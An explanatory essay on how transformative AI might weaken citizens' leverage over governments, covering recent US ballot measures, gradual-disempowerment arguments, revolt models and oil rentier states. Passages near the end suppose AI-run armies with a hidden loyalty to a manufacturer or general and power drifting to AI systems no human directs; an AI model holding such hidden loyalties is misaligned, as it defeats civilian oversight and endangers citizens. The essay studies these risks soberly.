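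These votes show that people will stop a building they dislike, but not that they want a share of the profits. When The Conversation's researchers asked people why they were opposed, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI and its industry. None of these categories is about who should receive the income from AI. A local ban also leaves the company free to build elsewhere.

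Many Americans worry about inequality when pollsters ask about it. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 54% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That view was held by 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

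Voters who want AI restrained disagree about who should do it. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI over a fast one, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Asked who should oversee the technology, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A politician who promised to be careful with AI could satisfy most of these voters without taking any power from AI companies.

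### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have taxed ownership directly, through a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. Real estate and some retirement assets would have been exempt. SEIU-UHW, a union of healthcare workers, proposed the tax to make up for federal health cuts, and most of the money would have gone to healthcare. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a fortune of about $200 billion, would have owed up to $10 billion. He told CBS News that he was "okay with that".

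According to Hwang's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count of 9 November, after opponents had spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. As more votes were counted, the share against fell to 52% by 20 November, ABC News reports in *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

They also passed Proposition 42, which bars the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets and other personal property except real estate. It led by 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. The ban is part of the state constitution, so only voters can repeal it. Robert Perlmutter, a lawyer, told the newspaper that a single ballot measure could lift the ban and impose a tax. The union has talked of trying again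 in 2028. Proposition 42 does not bind Congress, which could still tax the same fortunes.

In the same election, voters in three states approved higher taxes on large incomes:

| Measure | What it does | Result | Taxes gains on unsold shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 40 | 5% once on billionaires' wealth | Rejected | Yes |
| California, Proposition 42 | Bans new taxes on financial assets | Passed | Prevents it |
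| California, income tax | Extends a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000 | Passed | No |
| Washington | 9.9% on household income above $1 million | Upheld | No |
| Colorado | Graduated tax, with 8.4% on income above $1 million | Passed | No |

A Seattle surgeon whose household earns $1.5 million will owe $49,500 under Washington State's tax on high earners, while an AI founder whose shares gain $1 billion will owe nothing on that gain as long as she keeps them. Voters agreed to tax high earners, but the only measure that would have taxed the fortunes growing fastest in the AI boom failed.

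### Why did the wealth tax lose?

Californians extended the tax on high incomes on the same day they rejected the new tax, so they did not simply object to taxing the rich. The other obvious explanation is campaign money. Opponents advertised heavily on screens and by post, claiming that the new tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. They had also promoted rival ballot measures early in the year, which forced the union to spend most of its money collecting signatures, and by the autumn it could barely afford to reply.

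But voters rejected Proposition 41, another measure that could have blocked the billionaire tax, even though mostly the same donors funded it. Their money may have been more effective in campaigns with a simple message and well-known allies.

The opponents' main message was that billionaires would leave. Some already had, including the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page. A Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated that departing billionaires had taken about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. It also estimated that the tax might raise only about $30 billion, while the tax's supporters had promised $100 billion.

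Departures explain only part of that gap. If $540 billion was 30% of the total, California's billionaires had about $1.8 trillion before anyone left. A 5% tax would raise $90 billion from that, or $63 billion without the $540 billion. The other $33 billion of the gap must come from further assumptions, presumably about assets the tax would miss, more departures or income tax the state would lose.

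Economists including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax. They pointed out that venture funding in California had grown since the union proposed the tax, and that from 2019 to 2025 billionaires had paid state income tax equal to only 1.6% of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth. That is about $22 billion, or between $3 billion and $4 billion a year. If the people who left had paid 30% of that amount, California would lose roughly $1 billion a year. Even $30 billion in revenue from the tax would cover about thirty years of such losses, unless the Stanford figure already subtracts them. This calculation understates the possible losses because it leaves out the companies that founders might have started in California and the tax on shares they might have sold there.

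Party leaders gave Democratic voters conflicting advice. The California Democratic Party, Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna supported Proposition 40. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it and endorsed Proposition 42. His warning that the tax would damage the state's finances could give even voters who disliked billionaires a reason to oppose it. Some of the party's usual allies, including the state's largest teachers' union, also opposed the tax.

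Newsom also objected that the tax would bring in money only once, mostly for healthcare, while California's budget problems come back every year. He said he would prefer a national tax on billionaires, which they couldn't avoid by moving to Texas or Florida. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but his office replied that the proposal was still fundamentally flawed.

The tax would have passed if three in every hundred voters had changed their minds, so any of these explanations could have been decisive. The income taxes are not a clean comparison, because they faced far less opposition spending and had a more familiar design. The explanations also overlap. Brin left California, and his money then helped fund a campaign that warned of billionaires leaving. When owners can credibly leave, that warning is more persuasive in advertisements, and a governor has more reason to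 repeat it.

In November 2025 about 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. The government opposed the tax, and some business owners threatened to emigrate. Yet every Swiss canton already taxes wealth each year, at low rates. Swiss voters evidently tolerate a wealth tax that they and wealthy owners are used to, which suggests that a modest permanent tax might have a better chance than a large new one.

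### From votes to laws

The new Congress, which meets in January, will include some members who know AI law well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's original AI Act, both won House seats with help from Public First. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, has promised rules for chatbots and federal transparency standards.

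Democrats can begin with investigations, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Investigations could reveal some of what companies know about how their own models behave, and keep the subject in the news.

Passing laws is harder. Congress will have to start again on the FRONTIER Act, the most developed proposal for regulating the largest AI developers, and its sponsors still disagree about state laws. The proposed limits on chip exports may pass sooner, because they would be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sanders's proposed national ban on new data centres goes much further and is much less likely to pass.

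Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told the winners that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats do not have 60, so opponents of regulation can block most bills by keeping enough Republicans united. The network's allies in safe seats are therefore more useful to it than its record in close races would suggest. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", can also veto bills until January 2029.

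Some states may act first. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on building data centres. She defeated Greg Abbott after dismissing his pause on data-centre permits as "in name only". She can direct state agencies as Abbott did, but a lasting ban would probably require legislation.

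## Would governments stay accountable if they no longer needed citizens' labour?

An American governor who loses an election is required by law to hand over the office to the winner. He also has a practical reason to leave, since many police officers, tax officials and members of the National Guard would probably refuse his orders if he tried to stay. Some writers on AI think democracy depends on such practical reasons at least as much as on the law, and that these reasons would disappear if machines did nearly all the work.

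The argument concerns the most advanced forms of transformative AI, where software and robots can replace soldiers and tax inspectors as well as accountants. It mostly assumes that the machines do what their controllers want.

### What citizens can withhold

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep governments and markets working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is that governments and companies need people's labour, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate action, and that people underestimate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

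Governments need people's money. In 1990 the British government introduced a poll tax in England and Wales that charged nearly every adult in a district the same amount. Millions of people did not pay, and the courts could not pursue them all. Margaret Thatcher lost her party's support that November, partly because of the tax, and her successor abolished it. A government that taxes wages also has a financial reason to want people to be healthy and educated, because they earn more and so pay more tax.

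Taxes on employment bring in about two thirds of US government revenue. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would barely fall if households stopped paying taxes. The companies, however, could put serious pressure on the government by disputing their tax bills or threatening to leave. Much of the leverage that taxpayers now have would therefore pass to those companies.

People can also stop working. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp head of a new German government. The elected ministers fled, and their supporters called a general strike that cut off trains, gas and electricity. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. A power station that runs without staff would have kept supplying electricity during the strike, and AI systems in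 the ministries might have accepted instructions from anyone with the right passwords.

Soldiers can refuse too. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many moved slowly, and some officers did not carry out orders to drag members out. Enough members got in to vote against martial law within hours. But refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him, and other units carried out the attack. Refusal can also harm a democracy, as when the German army's commanders declined to defend the elected government against Kapp.

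Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that depends on human soldiers, even obedient ones, cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Robots have no relatives among the citizens, so a government that relied on them instead would be less constrained in this way.

Citizens' last resort against a government is revolt. Few people in a rich democracy think about it, but rulers may behave differently if they expect millions of people to accept anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check too, because a government with enough surveillance could predict unrest and break it up before it became dangerous.

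### Three versions of the argument

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, makes the argument in terms of trade. Its title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post argues that a machine's owner has always needed workers, because a machine may make a worker a thousand times more productive but produces nothing without one, and that AI that can do the whole job ends this need.

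The author imagines that 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. A strike would achieve nothing, because nobody would want the strikers' labour. A revolt would fail, because robot soldiers would never change sides out of sympathy. Sam Altman's plan for a fund that pays every American would depend on the owners' kindness, since they would gain nothing by paying.

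In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument from owners to all "powerful actors", including states. They think such actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the actors' hold on power by voting or rebelling. Silicon Valley companies have done their programmers' laundry because programmers were hard to replace. Governments pay for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always prefer a human teacher, that preference gives a government no reason to fund the school.

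Drago and Laine also expect competition to put generous governments at a disadvantage. If one country taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income, they might fall behind companies in a country that did not. Drawing on a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues, Drago and Laine find a precedent in ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, and it ruled everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. Robot armies would be more like bronze weapons than iron ones, at least if few people could afford them.

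In a democracy, however, lost tax revenue does not necessarily lead to lost public services. Governments collect relatively little tax from retired people and get almost no labour from them. Yet Social Security, the US public pension system, accounts for more than a fifth of federal spending, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut it because pensioners vote. A group can therefore keep its political power after it loses its economic usefulness. The example has limits, because pensioners have paid into the system and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. But it shows that Drago and Laine's conclusion follows only if both of the reasons they give stop applying, and that the loss of tax revenue alone is not enough.

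Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that does not require a selfish elite. A ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, and an army adopts it because a rival country has done so. Politicians begin to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Crime may fall and public services may improve. People still vote, but elections affect less and less of what the government does. Ordinary people may find the laws too complex to understand without their own AI system.

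They also see a danger in replacing lost wages with government payments, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A household that spoke out against the government might risk losing its only income. The government would find it harder to make such a threat if every citizen had the same legal right to the payment, but it could ignore that right if it controlled the courts.

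The works differ most over who would end up with power. In *The benevolence of the butcher*, the owners of AI would hold it. Drago and Laine expect the humans who lead states and companies to hold it, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think it could pass to AI systems that no human really directs, even if each system does what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues are also the most pessimistic about solutions and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Drago and Laine think people can still choose to develop technologies that keep workers useful.

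### When does revolt pay?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled the link between revolt and democracy mathematically, most fully in their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. In their basic model, a small, rich elite governs a poor majority that can overthrow it. A revolt permanently destroys part of the economy, and the poor share what is left.

Let *θ* be the share of income that goes to the elite and *μ* the share of output that a revolt destroys. The poor receive 1 − *θ* if they stay quiet and 1 − *μ* if they revolt. Revolt therefore pays when 1 − *μ* is larger than 1 − *θ*, which is the same as saying that *θ* is larger than *μ*. In an economy with an output of 100, the results look like this:

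| Elite's share of income (*θ*) | Share of output destroyed (*μ*) | The poor receive now | The poor receive after a revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 | Yes |

Suppose the elite takes half of all income, and a revolt would destroy 30% of output and leave the poor with the remaining 70%. The elite has good reason to make concessions, because it could give the poor 20% of total income and keep 30%, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing. If the elite instead takes 90% and a revolt would destroy 95% of output, the poor would get only 5% by revolting, less than the 10% they already have. The elite can then safely offer them nothing, although they are much worse off than in the first case.

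AI would probably raise the elite's share, because income would move from wages to ownership. Its effect on the damage from a revolt is much less clear. The damage could grow if fighting wrecked data centres and chip factories that take years to rebuild, or if owners could disable their systems before losing them. But it could also shrink, because past revolutions often ruined economies when managers and engineers fled, whereas robots would work for their new owners immediately. We can't tell from the model alone whether AI would make revolt more or less attractive.

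It also leaves out the possibility that a revolt fails, the factor that robot soldiers would change most. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and failure leaves the poor with nothing, the poor gain on average from revolting when *p*(1 − *μ*) is larger than 1 − *θ*. If a revolt destroys 30% of output, they need a chance of success above 71% when they receive half of all income, but just over 14% when they receive 10%. Extreme inequality could therefore lead people to revolt even when they are very likely to fail.

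A strong enough robot army could still deter the poor from revolting. If it reduced their chance of success to 1%, revolting would be worthwhile only once their share of income had fallen below 0.7%. Even that share might not leave them in poverty. If output had grown a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, they would have 70, more than the 50 they had at the start. Few people who lived that well would risk their lives for a larger share, so the poor might lose all influence over the government without going hungry.

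### Votes instead of promises

Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why an elite that fears revolt might give people the vote instead of promising them money. Revolts are hard to organise, and a good opportunity may come only during a recession or after a lost war. Once that opportunity has passed, the elite has no reason to keep a promise of money.

Suppose a country's output is 100 a year and the elite takes half. A revolt would destroy 30% of output and leave the poor with 70 a year, but they can revolt in only one year out of five. Even if the elite offered them all 100 in that year, they would receive 50 in each of the other four, for an average of 60. That is less than they could have after a revolt, so even the most generous temporary offer would fail to prevent one. The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor decide on taxes even in years when they cannot revolt.

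If the poor could revolt every second year, their average could reach 75, and the elite might keep power by paying them each time. In this model, promises are most credible when people can often enforce them. If AI made opportunities for revolt rare, people would have little reason to believe an owner's promise to share profits unless there were some other way to enforce it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known example is Britain in the early 1830s, when people rioted in several cities. Lord Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men, but most workers had to wait decades for it.

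The evidence for the theory is mixed. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000, and found conflict between elites and the masses over the distribution of wealth and income in just over half of cases. Such conflict drove fewer than a third of the moves back to dictatorship. Many countries evidently become democratic for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or quarrels within the elite, and AI might not affect those reasons in the same way.

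An elite can also choose repression. In the example, concessions cost it 20 a year. If police and soldiers cost 30 a year, the elite does better to concede, but if AI cut the cost of repression to 10, it would do better to repress.

Apart from China, most countries that lead in AI are already democracies, where elites might be tempted to take back the vote. In the model, they do this when they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes that voters impose. If voters take 20 from an elite that earns 50, a coup that ended these taxes would leave the elite richer as long as it destroyed less than 40% of the elite's income.

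Now suppose AI has raised the elite's income to 90 and voters still want 70 for themselves. They have to take 60 from the elite, which again keeps 30. A coup would now pay as long as it destroyed less than 67% of the elite's income. AI would increase the temptation, and it could also reduce the losses from a coup, because there would be no general strike like the one that defeated Kapp. Voters could make a coup less attractive by lowering taxes, but then the threat alone would have limited what they could ask for.

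Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion about dictatorships with a less formal argument. Some autocrats have built welfare states because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine expect such concessions to be unstable, since a ruler can always go back to repression. They also expect surveillance and cheap drones to make the threat of revolt much less credible. They think a country probably has to be a democracy before AI replaces its workers for its people to benefit.

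### The case that democracy would last

The strongest opposing case is a reply to the post *The benevolence of the butcher*, apparently by Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The commenter agrees that human labour will have no real economic value in the long run. He concludes that governments should own or tax capital and spend the proceeds on citizens, which he thinks would be easier than spreading ownership widely.

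He denies that this means relying on anyone's kindness. States collect taxes by threatening force, so companies have to pay even if they don't want to. If the state owns the capital, it does not need the threat. Citizens have to rely on the state, but in a democracy they can vote its leaders out.

The post's author thinks shares in an AI fund would be mere pieces of paper if a few people controlled the machines. The commenter replies that rich people's property is mostly paper too, 99.9% of it by his estimate. The owner of a data centre cannot personally defend it against thieves, let alone an army. She relies on courts and police to recognise her title, and on guards who could in principle rob her. Owners already depend on the goodwill of armed people, and the government commands far more of those people than any company does.

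Reliable AI might even strengthen the legal authorities. A parliament that passes a tax law today depends on thousands of officials to carry it out, and they may be slow, mistaken or corrupt. AI systems that followed the law exactly would bring the parliament's actual power closer to its formal power. Owners would benefit too, since the machines would also follow the laws that protect their property. But the government has the legal right to tax that property and command the army, so the commenter sees no reason why more obedient machines should favour owners over the state.

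He also doubts that labour's bargaining power explains much about democracy. He thinks the United States has avoided dictatorship for reasons that have little to do with labour's share of income being 60% rather than zero. A democracy has fewer rivals with a plausible claim to rule than historical monarchies had, and a better way to settle who governs next. He considers it reasonably likely that American democracy will collapse at some point, but not because labour loses its bargaining power.

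He also does not expect the change to be easy. He thinks tax policy will probably not adapt until it has to, and that ordinary people's incomes could fall far below the average if it does not adapt. He accepts that the possibility of revolts and coups now checks governments. A country with an automated army would need stronger formal checks to replace that possibility. He sees this as a difficult problem of institutional design, but does not think it requires holding back the technology.

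### Does habit outlast need?

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The post accepts that democratic institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but predicts that officials and owners will gradually discover they can get away with things they couldn't before.

Kings are the main historical test in the exchange. The commenter points out that nothing physically forced subjects to obey a king, since they could have ignored or killed him, yet monarchies lasted for centuries. The author answers that kings had to keep the trust of their lords, and that those who lost it could be executed, as Charles I and Louis XVI were. Once industry and firearms had made feudalism obsolete, most of the remaining kings disappeared or became figureheads. This history partly supports both views. Britain still has a king after all these changes, so an institution can survive for a very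 long time, but he no longer governs. Elections could likewise survive without giving voters any real power.

The author also explains why owners would gradually stop sharing. A company whose robots produce food can pay taxes that fund payments to citizens, who use the money to buy the food, or it can trade the food for things that other owners' robots make. If it pays the taxes, it has in effect given its food away. He expects owners to lobby over time for the second option, and politicians to listen because the state needs the companies' products.

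The commenter thinks this reasoning would prove too much. Workers physically run today's factories and the owners own them only on paper, so an argument from incentives could equally predict that workers will seize them. Workers in rich countries don't, the commenter says, because a revolution would be dangerous, its result uncertain, and most of them live fairly well. Owners with robot armies would run much less risk, but they could get most of what they wanted through lobbying, without violence. The commenter still doubts that anyone can forecast the outcome with confidence, because people in power always try to stay there, with varying results.

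The dispute overlooks how habits of obedience work. An official follows the law partly because she expects her colleagues to follow it. If a president ignored a court ruling, each soldier would have to guess what the others would do, and because they all know the law, they could expect each other to follow it. Another commenter suggests that rulers often survive because removing them would start a new struggle that most people expect to lose. This kind of stability can last even if nobody needs the workers, which supports the optimists, but it depends on there being many people whose expectations matter. If a president needed only a dozen technicians to command an army, he could persuade or replace them one at a time.

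### Who commands the automated army?

A private coup is the easier danger to dismiss. In theory, American defence contractors could already arm a militia and overthrow the government, but they would need thousands of people to keep the secret. One commenter in the 2023 thread replies that "an AI army doesn't snitch", so a single person who fully controlled one could strike without warning. But he doubts that anyone could build such an army unnoticed. He argues that if Elon Musk began making thousands of automated tanks for himself, the federal government would get involved long before they were ready.

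The same participant argues that the greater danger comes from armies that governments automate themselves. An administration might give generals broad control over robot forces because rival countries were doing so, without thinking much about safeguards. A later president who lost an election could claim fraud and stay in power with the help of only a few loyal people. The participant considers this unlikely in any particular country, but worries that it could happen in one or two over the next fifteen years or so.

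Both sides accept that a coup would be easier if it needed fewer people. The commenter replies that developers could also build AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and more reliably than an army can train recruits to. In South Korea, some soldiers obeyed the president and others stalled. Robots might all have stayed in their barracks or all have cleared the parliament, depending on their instructions. Automation would remove the uncertainty that now makes plotters hesitate, so much would depend on whose orders the machines put first when a president and a court disagreed.

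The post's author would split control of the machines among the citizens. Each person might hold part of a cryptographic key, a kind of digital password, and the machines would act only if enough people used their parts. This would back each citizen's share with actual control, but he admits that he does not know how to make it work. The system would have to give real power to thousands or millions of people acting together without letting any one person paralyse the country. The commenter thinks there are plenty of other ways to keep an army under civilian control.

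Armies also have to know what they have bought, and testing a tank on a firing range may not reveal whether its software has a hidden loyalty to the manufacturer or to a particular general. The commenter thinks this problem will be difficult for armies to solve even if developers learn to make AI systems reliable, and impossible if they do not.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude has already raised these questions. A private company that can refuse a government's orders is one more check on the government, at least while the government has no other supplier. But nobody elected the company, and it could also use that power for its own purposes.

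### Replies to the newer versions

The argument has become much better known since 2023. A reader later reviewed *The benevolence of the butcher* and called it the first good argument they had seen against a capitalist order surviving AI. Someone who seems to be the author replied, without much joy, that newer posts with the same message had become popular.

Drago and Laine accept the common objection that an incentive does not determine what a society will do, because cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. But they think incentives prevail in the long run, and cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that societies changed their values when they took up farming and again when they industrialised. Those changes took many generations. If institutions take a century or two to change, people will have far more time to adapt than Drago and Laine's warnings suggest, although AI could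 speed up the change.

Some sceptics also reply that abundance would make power less tempting. A general who can already have nearly everything he wants has little to gain from a coup and a lot to lose. This weakens the Acemoglu–Robinson calculation, which counts every extra dollar as equally valuable to the elite. The argument applies less to people who want power out of fear. A faction that expects its opponents to jail or kill it may try to strike first however rich it is, and such fears might be more common in a world where a few people could seize control.

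Another reply is that AI could help citizens as well as governments. A person with a loyal AI adviser could understand a 2,000-page bill, notice when officials broke the law and coordinate with millions of others. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. Better information would make voting more effective, but it would not give people anything new to withhold from a government that no longer needed their labour. Its value would therefore depend on whether the government still felt bound by the vote.

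Sympathetic readers complain instead that the scenarios are too vague to test or act on. They want a year-by-year account of what a particular government would do as its revenue and staff changed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, how complex legislation has become and how large a part AI systems play in courts and security forces. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% across OECD countries in 2022. They would treat a large rise as a warning sign. But this measure would not distinguish a government that taxed AI companies to support its citizens from one that was about to abandon them.

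The record of rich democracies is the most reassuring evidence. *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, on sociologist Lane Kenworthy's website, finds no general decline in public support for democracy in Europe and the United States. It also observes that countries with incomes above $10,000 per person have hardly ever lost democracy once they established it. Hungary may be an exception. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in 2020, after its government had weakened the courts and the press, mostly by legal means.

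This record supports the view that democratic habits are strong in rich countries. But almost all of those countries also needed their citizens' work and taxed their wages throughout the period, so the record cannot show whether democratic habits or this dependence on citizens kept them democratic. The closest test comes from countries that became rich without needing most of their people to work, most of which did so by selling oil.

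## Do oil-rich states show what happens when governments do not depend on taxpayers?

Most employed Kuwaitis work for the government, foreigners do most of the other work, and nobody pays income tax on wages. Oil pays for nearly all of this. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they live on income from an asset rather than taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine see them as a preview of what AI could do elsewhere.

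Most of that income is what economists call rent, a term they also apply to land. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the modern idea of the rentier state to Hussein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the term to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly and only a few people help to produce it. Countries that export coffee usually don't qualify, because coffee needs many workers and the money goes to the growers first.

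### Why rulers bargain with taxpayers

The theory draws on the history of European parliaments. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built their states largely to fight wars, and that raising the money forced them to bargain with the people who had it. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England was short of money for a war in France, so he had to confirm Magna Carta and promise not to impose certain taxes without the consent of the realm.

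In the model that Bates and Lien (1985) present in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, a government may let taxpayers influence its policies so that they pay more willingly. Taxpayers can gain more from this bargain if they can move their assets. Suppose a king demands 30 each from a landowner and a wool merchant. The landowner cannot hide his fields, so he pays in full. The merchant hides half his wool and pays only 15. If the merchant would willingly pay 25 in return for a say in trade policy, the king gains 10 by listening to him, but he has no such reason to listen to the landowner.

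Something similar happened in Kuwait before it had oil. Around 1910 its ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes to pay for fighting in the desert, and several leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and crews. Mubarak dropped the taxes and asked them to come back.

This theory implies that ordinary employees have less power than people who cite it often assume. Employers deduct income tax before they pay wages, so a nurse's income, like the landowner's fields, is hard to hide. If Bates and Lien are right, she may never have had much leverage as a taxpayer, so she would lose little if AI companies began to pay the taxes instead. The companies would be in the merchant's position, because they can book profits abroad.

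Some specialists doubt that taxes lead to democracy. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but hardly any pressure for democratic government.

### What oil money changes

A government with enough oil revenue can stop taxing people, who then have less reason to ask what it does with the money. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or make business owners so dependent on state contracts that they never organise against it. Ross calls these mechanisms the rentier effect. People may want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but the government can spend oil money on soldiers and police to stop them from getting it.

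Another explanation is social and does not depend on what the government does. Economic growth usually moves people into schools, factories and offices, where they learn to organise and acquire skills that give them bargaining power. Oil can make a country rich without these changes. AI could undo some of these changes in countries where they happened long ago, if it made the skills worthless.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

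Ross tested the theory on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He rated how democratic each country was from 0 to 10 and checked whether countries with large oil, gas and coal exports relative to their economies scored lower five years later. He accounted for their earlier scores, their income, the Muslim share of their population and whether they were among the rich countries of the OECD.

In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports equalled about 45% of output in 1995. That level of reliance on oil lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. The effect was not limited to the Middle East, and food exports had no such effect. It was also much weaker in richer countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people discovers an oil field that brings in $10 billion a year. Its democracy score falls by 0.93 points if average income was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16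 if it was $8,000.

Taxes seem to explain only a small part of oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic a year later, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared after two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their militaries than other countries did but did not have more soldiers. Ross calls these tests of the causes suggestive because the data were incomplete.

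He also reported in a footnote that when he compared each country only with its own past, he could no longer tell the effect of oil from chance. This is a serious weakness because Saudi Arabia, for example, might be undemocratic for reasons much older than its oil industry. Comparing it with Denmark would then wrongly make oil look like the cause.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006. They looked closely at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income grew in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Statistical tests covering up to 163 countries also showed no general harm to democracy.

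Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* but reached a different conclusion because they looked separately at the years after 1980. For most of the period since 1800, oil could hardly have affected any government. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to an estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

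The table shows how often countries became democracies before and after this change:

| Period and minimum yearly oil income per person | Chance per year, countries below the minimum | Chance per year, countries above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980, $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002, $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming a democracy each year from 1981 to 2002 would have had a 56% chance of becoming one over the whole period. At 1.56% a year, it would have had a 29% chance. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after 1980, but much more slowly than other countries. Oil seems to have helped dictators survive a period in which many others fell.

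The disagreement depends partly on what to compare an oil country with. Haber and Menaldo mostly compare it with its own past, which removes lasting differences such as culture. But if an oil country becomes slightly more democratic while similar countries without oil become fully democratic, oil may well have held it back, and the country's own history won't reveal that. Haber and Menaldo also compared oil countries with their neighbours. Andersen and Ross repeated that comparison and again found that oil's effect on democracy became more negative after 1980, although one of their four tests was inconclusive.

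Most of Haber and Menaldo's evidence comes from the years before the nationalisations. Those years are a fair test if oil harms democracy by making a country rich, whoever gets the money, but not if it does harm only when the government gets the money. The timing supports Andersen and Ross, but they admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The size of the effect also varies a lot with the year they choose as the turning point. A large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

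### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had been electing parliaments for more than 150 years when drillers found its first large oil field in 1969. Voters could therefore punish politicians who wasted the money. The government takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax. It puts its oil income into a national fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year.

Norwegians still pay high taxes on wages and a 25% tax on most purchases. Most of them work outside the oil industry, and their government needs both their work and their taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a lot of oil money without coming to depend on it, but not what would happen to a democracy whose people had no wages to tax.

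Kuwait had a stronger ruling family and weaker institutions. Merchants set up an elected council in 1938, the year drillers struck oil, but the ruler dissolved it within months. Once oil exports began in 1946, he no longer needed the merchants' money. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. In Kuwait, the ruling family gave merchants contracts and bought their land at high prices, and the merchants largely stayed out of politics.

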